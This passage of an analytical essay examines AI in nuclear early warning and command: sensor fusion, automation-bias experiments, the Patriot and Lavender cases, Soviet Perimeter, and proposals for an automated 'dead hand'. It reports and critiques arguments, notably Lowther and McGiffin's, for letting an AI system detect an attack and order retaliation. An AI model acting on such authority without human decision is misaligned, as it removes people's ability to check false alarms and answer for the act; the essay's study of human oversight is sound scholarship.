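The United States checks satellite warnings against radar, which works because the two systems produce different errors. Sunlight on a cloud can look like hot exhaust to a satellite, but it gives a radar no missile to track. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which wouldn't look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite.

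Good sensors can't prevent a false alarm if a system that handles their data adds missiles that don't exist, as happened in 1979 and 1980. Officers caught those errors because all four main command posts received data directly from the satellites and some radars, as well as NORAD's processed version. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two under most conditions before sending crews to their bombers.

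AI could weaken this check by combining the data too early. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss. This is sensible, since two faint signals in the same place are stronger evidence than either alone. But a model that has just received a satellite alarm might look for a radar track where it expects one and accept a fainter track than usual. The radar's confirmation would then partly repeat the satellite's mistake. A single model trained on one set of simulated attacks could also misread both feeds in the same way.

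The officer might see only a score of, say, 97 per cent, and have no way to tell whether it came from two sensors or from one sensor counted twice. The system would have moved from the third row of the example's table to the fourth, while the score on the screen suggested more certainty than before.

Engineers can avoid much of this by giving each sensor its own software, written by a different team and trained on different data, and by showing officers the separate results before combining them. NORAD took a similar approach with the backup computer it switched to after the second June alarm, which had completely different hardware and software from the one that failed.

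### What AI could improve

AI could still improve on the warning software of 1980. Agahi describes the contractor Northrop Grumman's work on machine-learning software for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect when a sensor's readings suggest a malfunction. *Out of the Loop Again* adds that AI might also miss fewer real attacks. That would be stabilising, because a surprise attack is more likely to succeed if it goes undetected.

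Software of this kind would have helped in most of the historical cases. In 1979 and 1980 it could have reported at once that the satellites and radars showed no attack. In 1995 it could have matched the rocket to Norway's advance notice, if someone had entered the notice into the system. But much of this doesn't need AI. NORAD's repairs after the chip failure included ordinary error-checking code and a message format that no longer resembled an attack report.

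The other benefit is time. If software rules out a fault in two seconds instead of six minutes, people could have almost six more minutes to think, but they may not get that time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect present-day AI to speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that decisions could become too fast for people to keep up without relying on AI. A government could prevent this by deciding in advance that any time saved goes to the people assessing the warning, but a rival's faster forces would make that rule harder to keep.

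### What nobody can train or test for

No nuclear missile attack is on record, so a classifier has to learn to detect one partly from simulations. The false attack in the 1979 alarm was itself a simulation, built to look like a real attack, and a model trained on such simulations might well have classified it as real with great confidence. Officers rejected it because satellites and radars had detected no missiles, not because the attack looked wrong.

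Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify by testing. A supplier might claim that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that from experience alone, a government would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, which is more than 800 years. Engineers can replay old sensor data much faster, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

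The 1983 false alarm came from an unfamiliar alignment of the sun and a satellite. The satellites were new, and their designers had chosen the viewing angle to keep sunlight out. A model trained on the data available that summer would have had few examples, if any, of that alignment. Today's software can calculate where the sun will be, because engineers learned from the mistake. The next unfamiliar case could be a new type of missile, or a satellite damaged during a conventional war.

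An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Hart and Goldwater worried that someone might feed stray data into the system just before a real attack, so that officers would be looking for a fault when the missiles arrived. If software filters out objects with a certain speed and shape, a missile designer who learns the rule can try to build missiles that match it, and someone who wants to cause a false alarm can try to use objects that don't. Petrov's reasoning can be exploited in a similar way now that it is famous, since a planner who knows that officers disbelieve small attacks might start with one.

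Agahi cautions that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell a launch from a threat. This is less true than it was, because a current language model could read the diplomatic cables and would certainly know Petrov's argument. But neither the model nor an officer could know what an enemy leader had decided that morning.

### Launch on warning and the time for doubt

The danger of a false alarm depends on how a government plans to respond to a real attack. *Launch on warning* means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The Arms Control Association says that the leaders of the United States and Russia both keep this option, and that each country has hundreds of warheads ready to fire within minutes of an order.

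In the estimates Barrett and colleagues use, an American president would have about 20 minutes to decide if missiles came from Russian silos. If they came from a submarine, the best guess is a little over 3 minutes and the most optimistic is 5.5. The false attack in 1979 included more than 200 submarine missiles, and officers needed up to six minutes, or eight by the other account, to be sure it was false. They had doubts within the first minute, but a president who meant to fire before the missiles landed would have had to decide before the officers were sure.

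In her thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, the naval officer Marsh models the American warning system. She finds accidental war "significantly more likely" under launch on warning than under "launch under attack", her term for a more cautious policy. The Pentagon, however, uses "launch under attack" to mean what others call launch on warning.

The case for keeping the option to launch on warning is that a Russian strike could destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos, so Russia must believe they might be launched before it arrives. Wright replies that in 2015 the loss of all 450 missiles would still have left about 1,050 warheads on submarines, which is surely enough to deter anyone. Officials also say that a president should have every option available, but this argument is weaker, because this option is the reason a president would have only three minutes to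 decide, over the telephone. *Prove It Before You Use It*, an essay by Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), offers the alternative of retaliating only once an attack is proven.

Some strategists have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. Such a system would save time by removing the chance to doubt a warning, but it would have to judge alarms correctly when, on any plausible estimate, most of them are false.

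Better warning systems could also make launch on warning more tempting. The risk of accidental war depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely a leader is to act on one. If AI made false alarms a tenth as frequent, but leaders trusted the system so much that they became twenty times as likely to launch in response to one, the risk would double.

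## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

People sometimes catch the machine's mistakes, but much less reliably than official promises of human control imply. In published experiments, the share of cases in which people followed a machine's wrong advice ranged from about one in twelve among West Point cadets to nearly all among professional pilots who saw a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. People catch more mistakes when they have separate information and time to look at it, but a president facing a missile warning would have little of either. No published experiment has tested the officers who assess nuclear warnings, so the evidence comes from other jobs and applies only in part.

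### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias takes two forms. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong prompt, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a computer's false fire warning. An *omission error* is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. In nuclear command, an officer would make a commission error by mistaking sunlight on clouds for an attack because software classified it as one. An analyst would make an omission error by overlooking a weapons site because a machine's summary left it out.

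The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called *algorithm aversion*. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry described a narrower failure, in which crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them while the system's data showed it climbing. On either account, the crew would have done better to trust the machine.

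### A false engine fire

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator, half with instruments only and half with a computer that also prompted them. The researchers told the students with the computer that it was fallible and that the instruments were always right. These students followed false prompts about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted them. They also missed 41 per cent of the events that the computer failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for the students without a computer.

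The computer still helped overall. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, students with the computer handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it, because the computer was right on 88 of them. They also underestimated its reliability, but their general distrust didn't make them check it in particular cases.

Professional pilots did no better in another simulator study. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, without confirmation from the five other indicators they had been reminded about. Afterwards they said the warning alone wouldn't justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that hadn't been there. An officer's sincere statement that he checked the evidence is therefore weak proof that he did.

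These results apply better to routine intelligence work than to missile alarms. The simulator's computer was usually right, but every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and officers who know this start out sceptical. AI could weaken that scepticism by filtering out the obvious false alarms, so that officers see only the convincing ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a research review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

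### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After each answer, they usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

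People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the task was harder. Those who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching was sometimes right, so these figures measure influence and not error. Many heads of government probably belong near the middle of that range, since they hear a great deal about AI but have rarely tested it themselves.

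Military training may help people catch an AI's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, against 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, getting 77 per cent right when practising, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and the two surveys were three years apart, so the comparison can't establish that training made the difference.

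The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer didn't mean rejecting the advice. The 236 cadets each had five of the easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them on average. That makes about 524 rounds with advice, close to the paper's count of 516.

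### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. They then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with their first answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and in 67 per cent of cases in an online experiment with 423. Overall, when the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. A machine that only displayed its answer in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

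The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their own memory, couldn't look at the marked image again, and never learned whether the robot had been right. Deferring makes sense in that position for someone who believes the adviser is more accurate, and the online participants did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but a president would be in a somewhat similar position, unable to examine the satellite data personally and with only the system's reputation to go on.

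An adviser can also change what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, where four to six million people would die depending on their choice. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, 48 per cent of the cadets moved towards that option, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again. Some of these changes may have come from asking the same question three times, which the study could not test because no group answered without advice. But of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the choice a president would face over nuclear use, and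 it had no correct answer that a reviewer could use to catch a mistake.

### Doctors and chatbots

The best evidence on people working with language models comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the rest. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

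The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases. That is about twelve minutes per case, which is longer than an American president might have to respond to an entire missile attack. The doctors were also working within their own profession. Their situation was most like that of an intelligence analyst using a chatbot, such as the analyst who misreported the Chinese ship's cargo.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among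 very experienced ones.

Doctors also leave good advice unused. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a trial of fifty doctors by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without one 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so pairing it with a doctor removed most of its advantage.

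### How much a reviewer adds

An example with invented numbers shows how the machine's mistakes and the reviewer's combine. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors leaves 5, which lowers the rate to 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent leaves 35, or 3.5 per cent.

Reviewers also overturn some of the 950 right answers. If the machine's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the right answers, the final error rate is

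*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

| Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Errors left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | None | 50 |
| 90% | 0% | 5 |
| 30% | 0% | 35 |
| 90% | 2% | 24 |
| 30% | 2% | 54 |

The weaker reviewer in the last row makes the result slightly worse than no review. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the machine's errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about 1.6 per cent of its right answers. For one who catches 90 per cent, the limit is 4.7 per cent. If the machine improved enough to err in only 1 per cent of cases, the limit would fall to 0.9 per cent even for the better reviewer.

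This count treats all errors as equally bad, but in nuclear warning they aren't. If a country's submarines could still retaliate later, doubting a real attack would do much less harm than believing a false alarm. A reviewer who leans towards doubt could then be worth having even if the total number of errors went up.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, as saying that it has "automated operations" that a human can override. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports that there were 11 launches in all, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft.

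The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile homing in on radar, and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The British inquiry found that the crew facing the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no data link to its headquarters. Such a link might have corrected the mistake. Horowitz and Kahn add that the system for telling friend from enemy failed, and that established practice favoured the automated settings. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that with a poorly trained crew such a system is "a de facto fully automated system".

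The Patriot case is the closest of the field cases to a nuclear warning. Software classified an object as an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time and believed waiting might get them killed. The main difference is that several command posts would review a nuclear warning, whereas a single battery could fire at an aircraft. That protection depends on the other posts having independent information, which the Patriot crew lacked.

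Organisations can use similar technology in quite different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis. According to a CSET summary of the paper, an organisation can build in automation bias through its doctrine, training and certification. The summary also warns that even successful efforts to reduce the bias may not prevent every accident; the *Vincennes*, for instance, carried Aegis.

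### Lavender and Israel's reply

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a system the Israeli army was using in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender rated residents by how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. They said the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. According to the article, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

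The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a later Washington Post investigation, concludes that the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. It says the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders chose to require before a strike.

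Outsiders can't settle which account is right. If the officers' figures were accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of those errors, because a civilian man would pass the check. If commanders had knowingly accepted an error rate of 10 per cent, the officers approving targets weren't failing at their task, but having them in the loop would still have meant little, because nobody had asked them to find those errors.

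### What makes a reviewer effective

The most important condition seems to be that the reviewer sees independent information. It isn't enough for the information to be available, since the students in the simulator had perfect gauges on the same screen and still followed the computer. In later experiments, Skitka gave students written scenarios that stated the computer's recommendation, what the gauges showed, and how reliable each source was. The preference for the computer disappeared, and when both sources recommended some action, students mostly followed the more reliable one. This suggests that the simulator students had never looked at the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them.

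In the scenarios, however, 61 students showed a different bias. When they imagined running a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed, they tended to follow whichever one called for an emergency shutdown, especially when a missed fault could release radioactivity. This bias is fairly harmless in a power plant because shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice. In a missile warning, the same bias could lead people to follow whichever source indicates that they must act now or lose their missiles, even though acting is more dangerous than waiting.

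People need time to check a machine's output. They defer more to the machine as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. They also defer more when their workload is heavy, especially if most of the machine's messages mean nothing. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

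Reviewers also need to be free to reject the machine's assessment. If an officer has to justify rejecting it but not accepting it, accepting is easier. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that standard procedures could tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior commanders would be at fault. Making people answerable for the outcome may not help much. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

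### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Several obvious remedies have failed in experiments. Skitka's group tried four on 144 students in the flight simulator. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested visible confidence ratings on doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in half the cases (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). In 2008, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested whether people check a machine more after seeing it fail in training.

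| Safeguard | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that users must verify | Students (Skitka) | No clear effect |
| The word "Verify" beside each prompt | Students (Skitka) | No effect |
| A second crew member | Students (Skitka) | No effect |
| Teaching the two forms of automation bias | Students (Skitka) | Wrong prompts followed fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6; missed events unchanged |
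| Accuracy rating and traffic light | 72 doctors (Qazi and colleagues) | Scores 7.6 percentage points higher |
| Seeing rare failures in training | 24 people (Bahner) | More checking, but still not enough |

In the simulator, adding a second crew member did not measurably increase the number of errors caught. If two people each caught half the errors independently, together they would catch three-quarters. Perhaps each relied on the other, or both relied on the computer. This should worry anyone who relies on the two-person rule in missile silos. The rule does help to prevent an unauthorised launch, but it may not help when both officers believe a false warning.

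Showing the machine's confidence is the most promising of the tested measures, though the trial probably overstated its benefit. The traffic light combined ratings from three language models made by different developers. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder to flag this way, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Showing the machine's reasons is less promising, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Links to the original intelligence would be more useful than an explanation because they give the reviewer something to check, but none of these experiments tested them.

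Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Measures like these reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals, so both may help, but neither is enough. Holbrook's participants gave a first answer before hearing from the robot and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. The doctors in Pakistan could decline to consult ChatGPT, and most consulted it anyway.

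In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a broader remedy, in which every nuclear-armed state would carry out *fail-safe reviews*. These are independent, periodic examinations of how accidents, misjudgements or unauthorised acts could lead to nuclear use. The United States held one in the early 1990s. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that human judgement remains central. She also wants reviewers to examine intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, not just the launch decision. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

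Nobody has measured whether such reviews reduce automation bias. A review would need to measure how many of the machine's errors people catch, because confirming that a person approves each step would not reveal the bias. Reviewers could run exercises in which some of the machine's assessments were deliberately wrong, then count the errors that staff caught and the correct assessments they rejected. These two numbers determined the result in the example of the 1,000 questions.

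Researchers already do something similar in hospitals. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes testing people with an AI that performs well, moderately or badly. The AI's help made people slightly better or much worse, and experts often struggled to recover from its mistakes. A nuclear command could run the same kind of test without revealing its software to a rival. But it would have to keep the planted errors off its live screens, since exercise data caused the false alarm of 1979.

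## Should a human decide even if a machine were more accurate?

A human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, although some of the usual reasons for this are weak. Whether missiles are on their way is a question of fact, and a government would be foolish to ignore a machine that answered it more accurately than its officers did. But firing back is a choice that accuracy alone can't settle. Even if the machine were accurate, one bad order or corrupted program could set off a whole arsenal, and people can guard against that. The same danger is a reason not to leave the choice to one president either.

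### The trouble with human commanders

In 1972 Soviet leaders took part in an exercise that began with a briefing on an imaginary American attack that killed 80 million people and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that this was definitely an exercise. Four years later Brezhnev had a massive stroke, but he remained leader of a nuclear superpower for nearly seven more years, mostly inactive.

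A machine doesn't have strokes or panic, and Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, think defenders of human control overrate what human commanders offer. They distinguish three things people mean by human intuition. One is spiritual access to moral truth, which some believe humans have but nobody can test. Another is the gut feelings that evolution gave us, which developed in a very different world and often mislead.

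Expert intuition is the most serious candidate for a human advantage over machines. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly match a new fire to ones they remember, and usually choose well. But the psychologist Paul Meehl found that even crude statistical formulas matched or beat the predictions of clinicians. Daniel Kahneman reconciled the two findings by arguing that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns, practice is frequent and feedback is quick and clear. War rarely meets these conditions, and many people die in it before they can learn from their mistakes.

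This is a good argument against the idea that presidents have a gift for nuclear decisions, since none has ever faced a nuclear attack, let alone had practice, but it's a poorer argument for machines, which have had no practice either. Gerras and Hill reply that newer AI needs far fewer examples, and that a machine can survive its errors and learn from them. That may be true of a drone, but after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to retrain the system. Gerras and Hill ask only for research that treats human superiority as a theory to test, not for machines to take over now. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the same college, Pfaff (2026) argues that how well a machine works with its human team matters more than its reliability alone.

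Brezhnev's trembling is also ambiguous evidence. A frightened leader may misjudge an alarm, but fear of what nuclear weapons do is probably one reason leaders haven't used them since 1945.

### A "dead hand" for America

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue for automation because a president might have six minutes at most to decide how to respond to an attack. Hypersonic cruise missiles might arrive six minutes after launch, and other new weapons are hard to detect at all. They propose that the president choose responses in advance, and that an AI system detect an attack, select the response that fits and order it.

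This would leave some of the decision with a person, since the president would have approved every option. But the machine would judge whether an attack was happening and how to classify it.

Lowther and McGiffin list three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack coming, or put missiles close enough to its rivals to frighten them into arms control. They also concede that AI has failed many times, and that no system can learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They write that their main concern is that Washington stop ignoring the problem, not which solution it picks.

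O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that short warning times are a new problem, since Soviet submarines could fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it would give leaders more time, though less idea of where it would land. O'Brien adds that a Go player can see every piece on the board, while in a war an enemy would feed false data to the sensors and destroy them. He prefers cheaper ways to give leaders more time, such as mobile command posts or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. The president could also send submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, as British prime ministers do, with orders that the captain would open if the government were destroyed.

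O'Brien's remedies seem better suited to the problem, because a president who can retaliate later has little reason to automate the response. O'Brien's doubts about whether AI can interpret ambiguous data are less convincing, because models have improved greatly since 2019.

### What Perimeter left to people

Advocates and critics both cite Perimeter as a precedent. Soviet engineers built the system so that their country could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders or cut their links to the missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the procedure around it.

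In peacetime the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order. If a serious warning came in, a duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a *preliminary command*, which made a launch possible but didn't order one. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

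The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to act if the leaders couldn't. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre were gone. Perimeter would then launch rockets that would radio the launch order directly to the missile silos as they flew over.

The rockets certainly existed. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, explained that the first had been relaying a launch order to the second. Accounts still differ on whether anybody at the reserve post had a choice. Blair interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, and wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. According to an extract from the book *The New Fire*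 in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the decision rests with a junior officer in the bunker.

The witnesses also contradict each other. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, summarises a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure could trigger the rockets with "no need for anyone to push a button", but that the system was switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design the trigger, told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it and that it never entered service. Surikov added that Korobushin had advised Akhromeev to reject it. Both records come from notes, not recordings.

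A document from 1985 supports Surikov's account. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reports that in this document the Communist Party official Oleg Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He would hardly have complained if the system had been running. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never operated Perimeter automatically and that a person would still have had to assess the situation. The document can't rule out later changes. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, says that Russia has modernised Perimeter, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*.

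Perimeter is therefore a weak precedent for letting a machine decide. It resembles an American arrangement that Blair describes, in which commanders from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, may also have been meant to calm the country's leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Russian specialists, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, explain that guaranteed retaliation was meant to stop an overeager Soviet leader from launching too soon. A leader who knows the country can retaliate even after being attacked has less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, although submarines give much the same assurance without one.

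### Do automated threats work better?

Some strategists see another advantage in giving up control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but it is easier to believe if a machine would carry it out automatically. The usual comparison is with two drivers speeding towards each other, where the one who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve.

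Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin controlled the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically, and Western intelligence had confirmed that it was switched on.

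| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated against human-controlled | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | About 9 points lower |

The MPs' answers are the most interesting because politicians would make the actual decision. They didn't think the machine was more likely to fire, yet fewer of them wanted to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can reason with a computer. Or the MPs may have thought an automatic launch system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

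The effect was fairly small, and the scenario left out the main practical difficulty, which is that a real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was on and nobody could switch it off. In the first experiment, members of the public also thought an automated system was about 13 points more likely to fire by accident, although MPs saw no clear difference. Schwartz and Horowitz warn against building such systems. Their results are still a reason to worry, because in this scenario the threat helped an invader keep what he had taken.

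### Someone must answer for the act

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that nobody could fairly be blamed, because the programmers couldn't predict what the machine would choose, the commander didn't choose it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. In his view, a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death, so using such weapons is wrong.

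His critics think people can fill this gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that officials could set the failure rate they would tolerate, as they do for other engineered products, and answer for that choice.

These replies work fairly well against Sparrow's argument in the nuclear case. A president who switched on a dead hand would be responsible for what it did, even if he hadn't chosen the exact minute of the launch. The argument requires only that a person make a decision at some point, which could be months before the launch.

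A law could name one person as responsible, but it couldn't make that person take the choice seriously. Toni Erskine, who has worked with Steven Miller on AI and the choice to go to war, warned in 2024 of "misplaced responsibility", where leaders treat a machine as if it could carry the blame and so become less restrained. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* (Common Dreams, 2026) similarly warns that leaders would use AI to escape the judgement of history. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, adds that greater autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it less clear who is answerable.

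### The choice is about values

Even with a perfect forecast, someone has to supply what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement. This includes deciding how many foreign civilians a government may kill to protect its own, and whether there is any point in retaliating once deterrence has failed. In a democracy, people expect the leaders they elected to make these decisions.

Erskine and Miller identify four complications that AI brings to decisions about war: the displacement of human judgement, automation bias, changes to institutions and chains of command, and problems of legitimacy. If neither citizens nor other governments can follow a system's reasoning, they have little basis for accepting a war it recommended. Erskine also worries that a confident prediction of an enemy attack could make a preventive war seem permissible when it isn't. The governments that invaded Iraq made a similar case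 without AI, and a machine's reputation for accuracy would have made their case more persuasive.

One reply is that leaders could settle the values beforehand and let a machine apply them, which it might do more faithfully than a tired president. The present system also isn't especially democratic, because voters have never approved the details of a nuclear war plan.

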